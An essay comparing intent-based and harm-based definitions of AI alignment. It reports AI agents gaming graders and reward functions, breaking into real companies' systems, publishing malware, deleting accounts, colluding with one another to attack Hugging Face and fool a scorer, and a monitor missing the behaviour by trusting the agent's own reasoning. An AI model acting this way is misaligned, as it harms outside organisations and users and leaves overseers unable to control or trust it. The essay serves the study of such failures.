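They also object to studies that don't rule out more ordinary explanations. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and they accept this as good evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, and an unexpected move may just be a bad one. In other experiments, researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, then interpret its wavering as resistance to shutdown. A model might waver in the same way, without seeming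 sinister, if someone told it to recommend one dessert and also that another was better.

Their last complaint is about language. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and whose performance doesn't predict how he'll behave offstage. The comparison fits some of the Anthropic results well. In 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It is doubtful whether a model that believes an experiment is fictional intends to sabotage a real one.

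One reply is that a single case is enough to show that dangerous behaviour is possible. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can reveal risks, but they compare a single case to a tennis player calling one good serve out. Only a pattern of such calls would show whether he was cheating or mistaken. Another reply is that the stakes are high enough to justify accepting weaker evidence. Summerfield and colleagues answer that this invites bias and could discredit the whole field. A possible compromise is for a company to restrict an agent's permissions on weak evidence without claiming to know what the agent intended.

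Some researchers would say that a model's inclinations don't matter if it is capable of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the capability is a risk, but consider it a different order of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That is less reassuring when the person giving the instructions is malicious or misinformed.

They concede that AI research differs from the ape research in one respect. AI models are improving fast, so waiting for every possible control could make a study much less useful. They also don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They want researchers to count how often a behaviour occurs, include proper controls, say in advance what would count as scheming, and avoid words like "pretending" unless the evidence supports them. Anthropic's 2026 report meets some of these demands. It gives frequencies,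 and its labelling experiment has the kind of control they ask for, though most of its scenarios are still elaborate fictions.

The comparison with actors is a bigger problem for the definition by intent than for the definition by harm. An actor who plays a saboteur damages nothing, but an agent that plays one with real permissions can delete a database. Whether the agent was playing a part makes no difference under the definition by harm, but under the definition by intent, someone has to decide whether the part's aims count as the system's, even though a different prompt could give the system a different part.

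## How harm arises without a harmful aim

An agent can do serious damage even if it neither wants to nor is role-playing a character who does. Its developers may have given it a badly specified goal, or its instructions may have gaps. It may behave inconsistently, or try too hard to please its user. It may also behave well on its own but do harm in combination with other systems. The definitions by intent and by harm classify many of these cases differently, and the definition by harm is sometimes more lenient.

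### Badly specified goals

The standard example is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in a December 2016 post called *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They had trained it to play the video game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress, and the agent learned from the points. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, knocking them over. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

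The agent in the boat-racing game was trying to collect points, not to win the race as its designers intended, so it is misaligned under the definition by intent. Yet this best-known example of misalignment doesn't count as misalignment under the definition by harm, because the boats weren't real and nobody was hurt. It is still worrying because the same kind of training might produce harmful behavior outside a game.

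Engineers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing the task the measure stands for. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes two more recent cases. In one, the model had to speed up the code for training a language model. It found a function that the testers weren't timing and moved the computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In the other, it had to build a forecasting model and trained that model on the data the grader would use to test it.

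Anthropic has since measured how reward hacking affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. Its post of 31 August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, concerns several incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. ITmedia's Japanese account, *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化*, reports that Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in February while training Mythos Preview and threw away three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had problems, but *Agents and AI Security*, from MINT Research, explains that this figure includes broken tasks and wrong settings as well as reward hacking. Reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about these environments as false alarms.

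Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real environments where it had found reward hacking or thought it possible. ITmedia reports that in simulations this model tried to break out of its isolated test environment, attacked internal systems and other organisations' infrastructure, and altered its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did anything comparably dangerous.

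The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training, where most environments are sound. The attacks also took place only in simulation. Anthropic suspects that biased reasoning and recklessness, as well as reward hacking, contributed to the real break-ins.

An earlier Anthropic paper, from November 2025, found something similar. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers also tried telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. It still hacked the coding tasks almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. The effect of learning a shortcut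 apparently depended on whether the shortcut went against the model's instructions.

Training on a badly specified goal can start without any harmful aim and still produce a model that seems to have one. Once the model sabotages safety tools, it is misaligned by intent, even if the developers' only mistake was a careless scoring rule.

Milder cases are harder to classify. BrowseComp is a benchmark of how well models find obscure information on the web. The Decoder reports that in two of its 1,266 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, worked out which test it was, and wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Anthropic treats this as a warning sign but not as an alignment failure. That is understandable, because the model's task was to find an answer and it did. But a model that has recognised a test of web searching presumably has some idea that the testers want it to search,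 so Anthropic's judgement seems too lenient under Christiano's definition.

### Gaps in the instructions

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing how well the model could invent sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was about a homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

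The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's 9 October report, which says the instructions barred Claude from buying anything, logging in, opening accounts or giving out personal data. They also told it not to "submit anything destructive", but they "did not rule out form submissions". An invented witness statement in a murder case is arguably destructive, so the false tip resulted partly from what the list omitted and partly from how the model interpreted it.

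Anat Lior, a law professor who wrote about the case in PhillyVoice, thinks the model treated anything not on its list of forbidden actions as acceptable. A human worker with the same list would still know not to send the police a made-up eyewitness account. Lior proposes telling agents what they may do instead of only what they may not. This would help in many cases, but perhaps not here. The model's job was to carry out tasks on webpages, so a list of permitted actions might well have included filling in forms, which would have covered the police form too.

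*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) explains why such lists are not enough. People give an agent a task, software controls the individual operations the agent may perform, and the harm appears in the overall outcome. A user can approve 47 operations one by one without approving their combined effect. Huang's examples include an Amazon coding tool that decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon's engineers had authorised the tool to help with code, but nobody had authorised that decision.

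A complete instruction can fail too. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. It kept deleting after she sent stop commands from her phone, so she had to shut down the process by hand.

By the intent definition, whether the false tip was misalignment depends on what Haiku 4.5 was trying to do. Search Engine Journal reports that, from the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says its view may change. Anthropic also warns that a model's own explanations can't reliably establish its motives, according to a Russian account, *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026). If Anthropic is right,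 the false tip is one of the mistakes Christiano allows an aligned system to make, because the model didn't realise that its operator would mind.

The action isn't clearly misaligned under the definition by harm either. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, so it did hardly any harm. The expected harm was greater, because the model couldn't have known that the tip would go to spam. A believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. Hubinger's version of the definition depends on whether people would judge the action bad, and the police did. They also called the delay of more than two months before they heard about it "unacceptable".

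Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, quotes a White House statement that describes the incidents in Anthropic's report as "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Fraud normally involves deceiving someone on purpose, but Anthropic thinks the model was not doing that when it sent the tip.

Most of the other incidents are examples of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes this description. The false tip doesn't fit it well, because nothing was blocking the model. In a better example, Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's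 server, and used the flaw to finish its calculation.

In two more incidents, models submitted forms they shouldn't have. An unreleased research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. When it couldn't use the copy, it submitted the real form on the government's website. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times because it expected a further confirmation page. The logs would look much the same each time, with a model sending a form that nobody wanted it to send, but the remedies are different. Clearer instructions might have prevented the false tip, but they wouldn't have helped Haiku 4.5, which already had clear instructions and misunderstood the page.

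Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it trusts its safeguards. Outside the laboratory, such mistakes could become common just because agents do so many tasks. Lior calculates that if agents carried out a million tasks a day and made a particular mistake once in every 10,000, it would happen about 100 times a day.

### Inconsistent behaviour

A system can also do harm without consistently pursuing any goal. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines whether capable models will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving incoherently. Its title draws on a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so that no single goal describes what they do.

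The paper divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer. Variance is the inconsistent part, which shows up when the model gives different answers to the same question. The paper defines error-incoherence as the fraction of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose a question has four options and the correct one is A. We run the model many times and record each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the option it picked and 0 for the others. The squared bias is the squared distance between the average answer and the correct one, and the variance is the average squared distance between the individual answers and their average. Four imaginary models would score as follows:

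| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A in 70% of runs, B, C and D in 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |
| A in 70% of runs, B in 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |

The researchers applied this kind of measure to reasoning models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. In general, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models were more incoherent in some experiments and less so in others. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. As these networks grew, their systematic error shrank faster than their variance, so variance came to account for most of their remaining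 error.

Some researchers conclude that failures dominated by bias will look like misalignment, with a system steadily pursuing the wrong objective, while failures dominated by variance will look more like industrial accidents. If future models mostly fail in the second way, developers should worry relatively less about a machine with a coherent plan against them and more about one that usually runs a power station properly but one day does something senseless.

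The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper's conclusions go further than its results. The mixed findings on model size support this complaint, since the forecast is about models much larger than those tested. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

The table shows two weaknesses in the measure. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If a model goes from always answering B to giving the correct answer, A, in 70% of runs, with its mistakes evenly spread, its total error falls from 2.0 to 0.6 but its incoherence rises from 0% to 80%. More seriously, a model that makes the same mistake in 30% of runs counts as 70% incoherent. In the scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in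 11 of 20 runs. If we count those runs as one kind of error and the other nine as correct, the measure treats 45% of the error as random variance, even though the sabotage was purposeful in every run where it happened.

The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues also provides newer evidence of systematic failure, since Mythos Preview's errors depended heavily on whether they would protect the refusals. Industrial accidents can be systematic too, as when MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down every time it received the same false reading.

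Even so, some failures surely are inconsistent, and the definition by intent is hard to apply to them. If an agent deletes the live database in one run out of a hundred and carefully checks it in the other 99, there may be no good answer to what it is trying to do. Christiano allows that a system can be aligned in one situation and not in another, but here the situation is the same each time. Under the definition by harm, the bad run is clearly misaligned. To judge the agent as a whole, though, someone has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, because no agent that acts in the world will have a rate of exactly zero.

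### Pleasing the user

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters its users and agrees with them whether or not they are right. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

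Nothing in the update appears to have been intended to cause harm. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automatic tests, and a small user trial suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead with the release.

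This resembles the boat race, with approval in place of points. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had already shown that people comparing answers sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their preferences could learn to flatter. Flattery can also change the person who supplies the score, which has no equivalent in the boat race.

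Researchers have since measured both how common sycophancy is and what it does. In mid-2025, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, so the problem extended beyond one company or one bad update. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in its own test. The test used prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, so these figures don't measure how often people meet flattery in ordinary conversations.

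In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

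The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether any friendships ended. But they give good reason to think sycophancy is more than an irritating tone of voice. They also suggest that user ratings won't correct the problem, since people rated the harmful answers higher.

If alignment is defined by intent, whether the updated model was misaligned depends on whose wishes count and on what "want" means. It was misaligned if the operator was OpenAI, which didn't want a flatterer. But if the operator was the user, the model was giving many people what they wanted in the everyday sense. Some were so attached to GPT-4o that they complained when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, until the company restored it for paying customers. Christiano's idealised sense of "want" avoids this result, because most people would presumably prefer, on reflection, honest advice about a quarrel. And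 a model that seeks approval for its own sake, like the agent that fetches oranges, isn't trying to do what the user wants in either sense.

Defining alignment by harm handles the quarrel more easily, because both the user and the friend who never gets an apology may be worse off. The friend isn't a user and gave no rating, so the training signal doesn't represent them. But the baseline for measuring harm is hard to set, since some of these users would otherwise have found a person to agree with them.

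### Interaction

Sometimes no single system does anything objectionable, and the harm comes from a feedback loop or a group of systems. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyzes a mathematical model of software that recommends where police should patrol. The software learns from the crimes police discover, but police mostly discover crimes where they patrol, so its recommendations influence the data it learns from next.

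Ensign and colleagues modelled this with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose a city has two districts, red and black. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the district of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

If crime is equally common in both districts, the patrols should be split evenly, but the urn doesn't ensure this because the effects of early random draws persist. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so half the time one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

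If crime is slightly more common in one district, the result is more extreme. Let p be the share of red balls, a the chance that a patrol in the red district finds a crime, and b the chance in the black district. On average, each day's patrol changes p by an amount proportional to:

p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

If a is larger than b, this is positive until p reaches 1, so in the long run nearly all patrols go to the red district. With a at 12% and b at 10%, the red district would get about 55% of patrols if they were divided in proportion to crime, but in the urn model it gets almost 100%.

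Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the reports don't depend on where the police are, but Ensign and colleagues show that they don't remove it entirely. Their remedy is to count a discovery less often when the police were likely to be in that district anyway. If the software adds a red ball only with probability 1 − p after a crime in the red district, and a black ball only with probability p after one in the black district, the share of red settles at a/(a + b), which is the 55% in the example. The model is much simpler than a real city, but it shows that the loop can start without prejudice in the software or the police.

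Nothing here seems misaligned by intent. The police want patrols where the crime is, and the software's forecasts are as good as its records allow. Yet residents of the red district face far more stops and arrests than the difference in crime could justify, while the other district loses its patrols. This can count as a failure under the definition by harm, but anyone applying that definition has to specify which system failed. Blaming the forecasting software alone overlooks how the police collect their data. If the system is the whole arrangement of software, patrols and records, then alignment is no longer a property of an AI system.

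Groups of AI agents raise the same question. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, which compared single agents with groups that worked together as a consultancy or a software team. The groups met business goals better but did worse on ethical criteria, even though developers had trained the underlying models to be aligned. One possible reason is that when several agents divide up a job, each sees only its own part, and an ethical objection is easiest to notice when looking at the whole plan.

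A company that tested each agent separately could therefore approve all of them and still get a harmful result from the team. Großmann claims more generally that alignment doesn't compose, meaning that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. Testing the team as a unit would catch some of these failures, but he doubts it would catch them all, because the team will itself interact with people, institutions and other companies' agents. For example, nobody could have found the predictive-policing loop by testing the software without the police.

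## Anthropic's two verdicts on the same incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic attributed a set of break-ins by its Claude models mainly to faults in its tests. In September it concluded that the models were also misaligned. Between the two verdicts, it had learned fairly little about the damage but a lot about how the models had reasoned.

The incidents all happened in cybersecurity tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. The prompt didn't limit where they could look. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's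 released products.

### What the models damaged

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most damage. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four runs, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), examines one of these runs closely. In that run, the model downloaded every user's email address, copied chat histories and deleted a user's account.

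Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The malware was available for less than an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new software in isolated environments to check it. Even so, Mythos 5 got into one firm's live database as a result.

An unreleased research model broke into another company's systems and downloaded files. In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 took over an outside organisation's machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information. When Anthropic published its July post, it had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed anything.

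### The July verdict

On 30 July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its test.) Anthropic argued that the models had pursued the task they were given and no goal of their own, and that they attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that these were part of the simulation.

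This treats the models like the agent whose engineer wrongly tells it that the database is unused. Anthropic, the operator, gave the models false information, and they acted on it. Under Christiano's definition, an aligned system can make this kind of mistake.

But some facts in the July post already fitted the verdict badly. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, the correct year. Anthropic conceded that a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer just a test.

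A month later, Anthropic blamed the models' alignment as well, but still held the test partly responsible. It also said its conclusions depended on questions it hadn't answered, such as whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that they were on the real internet.

### Why the verdict changed

The September 9 report identifies two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning. Biased reasoning is interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Anthropic still found no goal beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to hide anything or escape oversight.

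Anthropic now says its July claims about the models' beliefs were too strong to be "based solely on what Claude said it believed". For the September report, its researchers also questioned the models, looked at their internal activity, and reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. The results for Mythos 5 worried them most.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 was unable to recognise the real internet. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each item that its tools had returned during the incident, on its own. These copies judged 79% of the items to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for only three items, or about 1%. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and had not addressed the question for the remaining 27%.

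Part of this gap may be reasonable. The copies saw each item without the earlier transcript, so they presumably hadn't read Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts that assurance should interpret the same item differently. Still, a drop from 79% to 1% is very large, and Mythos 5 never tested its assumption systematically.

The reruns are stronger evidence. The researchers went back to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the software, added signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue many times. It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time whether the added signs pointed to a real system or a fake one. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

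If Mythos 5 had acted only because it believed in the simulation, weakening the belief should have made it act less often. The researchers did stop the model from ever publishing the software by its original route when they inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 would apparently stop if it was certain it would harm outsiders, but not if harm was merely likely.

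It also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. The model never stopped in reruns without a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. When the researchers inserted one, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since.

### Asking the model and looking inside it

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to publish the software, it said they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published, more than a thousand actions later, the figure was close to zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating.

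The model's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that the researchers described as private notes. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. When pressed in cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, the model switched to claiming certainty in 56% of them and stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7%.

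Anthropic argues that because some of these answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. This argument assumes the model had a settled belief to report, but it may have produced whatever answer fitted the latest question. Anthropic's finding that small changes in wording changed the answers supports this possibility.

The evidence from inside the model is weaker. One tool translates a model's activations into written explanations. Mythos 5 referred to its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tool's explanation indicated that the surroundings were real, although the model had written nothing of the kind. A second tool found traces of words like "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called its surroundings simulated (11.6%) than in comparable text (8.2%). However, the first tool's explanations can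 contain fabricated details, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

The reruns also have limits. They start from a transcript in which the model is often already misbehaving, and other language models classified most of the results. Anthropic is therefore more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage. The rerun results are mostly differences of this kind, and they are the best support for the new verdict.

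Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, would have caught the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was a simulation, the same mistake Anthropic had made in July. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the prompts, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

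### The research model and Opus 4.7

The research model tried much harder to find out where it was. Its original target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. Separate copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, while the model itself had counted only 31%. When the researchers replayed the period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

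In July Anthropic had found it reassuring that this model eventually recognised a real company and stopped. The reruns suggest that this was luck. Starting from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It always backed off if the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real, and never did if they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. So evidence that the company was real did affect the model's behaviour, but the real name alone was rarely enough to make it back off.

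Another rerun supports part of the July verdict. When researchers told the research model that it could abandon the exercise without penalty if something in the test had broken, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its own incident, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. Both models might have done no damage if the tests had given them a working way to stop.

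Opus 4.7 mostly didn't claim to be in a simulation. When the researchers asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it said it was authorised to access the system. It thought the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise. But when the researchers asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no permission.

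Opus 4.7 acted against the company in 69% of reruns, and still did so in 67% when given more evidence that the company was real. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read data. A note from the operator reduced it to zero.

| | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it usually wrote about the target** | It is simulated. | It is part of a replica of the internet. | It is real, but part of the exercise. |
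| **What made little difference** | Signs that the internet was real | A real company's name | Proof that the company was real |
| **What stopped the attack** | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the company was real | A note from the operator forbidding access |

In July, Anthropic said Opus 4.7's break-in had the most serious impact, but in its September assessment it is more concerned about Mythos 5. In September it therefore ranked the models by how they reasoned rather than by how much harm they did.

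### Testing newer models

Seven runs are too few to show how often a model behaves like this, so Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents. A model could solve one exercise only by going outside its limits. In 82% of runs of that exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

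Anthropic advises caution about these figures because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that its surroundings were fake in some way. But Mythos 5 had already mistaken the real internet for a simulation, so a model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation could still cause real harm.

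Anthropic says Mythos 5 did worse than its other released models in all of these replications, but Anthropic's chart doesn't quite support this. In a separate set of tasks that tempted models to leave an isolated environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Opus 5 tried in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 never did.

Training may explain part of the difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The configuration error that let the models reach the internet doesn't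 explain this difference.

The improvement seems to have continued. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment. Mythos 5 used forbidden files or credentials in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives lower rates for Anthropic's Siren test, but the same ranking of models. However, Mythos 5.2 suspects that it is in a test more often than earlier Claude models did, so its good results may be weaker evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

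The false statement about internet access can't excuse everything Mythos 5 did, either. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access in its own test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model exceeded the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

Outsiders haven't yet confirmed either of Anthropic's verdicts. METR has an agreement to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks such investigations should establish the "motives" behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training produced them. As of late November 2026, METR doesn't seem to have published its findings. METR staff's October *Review of the "Misalignment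 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own August report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's November report on Anthropic's research as separate from its work on the break-ins.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

METR has helped investigate a similar attack from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents wrote to themselves and to each other.

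OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

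These agents had no comparable false belief to excuse them. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined in because they thought research into cheating would be useful to the whole group, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly took part.

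Anthropic found that its own models had each worked alone and concealed nothing. At least 20% of the OpenAI agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, although they always reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Some also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so it is harder to say that they had no goal beyond the assigned task.

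Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from the report, though they say any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. Their account of the agents' motives also relies heavily on written reasoning, a kind of evidence Anthropic had trusted too much in July. But a model's admission that its action isn't allowed is better evidence than a claim that it is, because a model under pressure to finish a task has an obvious reason to make the claim and much less reason to make the admission.

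Anthropic built a simplified simulation of this attack as well. None of its released models attacked Hugging Face in the simulation, but the model it had deliberately trained on reward hacking did in 38% of runs.

### How each definition judges the models

If alignment is defined by intent, the operator is the company running the test. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted its models to attack outsiders, so whether the models were aligned depends on whether they knew this, or would have known it if they had been trying to do what the company wanted.

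| | Definition by intent | Definition by harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.7** | Aligned if it sincerely believed it had permission, but it hardly considered the question | Misaligned, because it exposed users' data and deleted an account |
| **Mythos 5** | Doubtful, because greater doubt about the simulation didn't change its actions | Misaligned, because it got into a company's live database |
| **Research model** | Probably aligned at first, but doubtful in the reruns where it recognised a real company and went on | Misaligned, because it broke into a company's systems |
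| **Early Opus 4.6** | Probably aligned, because it took its targets for part of the exercise and tried to give up | Misaligned, because it took over an outsider's machine |
| **OpenAI's agents** | Misaligned, because they knew the attack was out of scope | Misaligned, because they broke into Hugging Face |

Defining alignment by harm leads to the same verdict every time, and would have done so on 30 July without any reruns. The organisations that were broken into might well prefer this definition. But it treats the early Opus 4.6, which repeatedly tried to stop, like the OpenAI agents that knew they were out of bounds.

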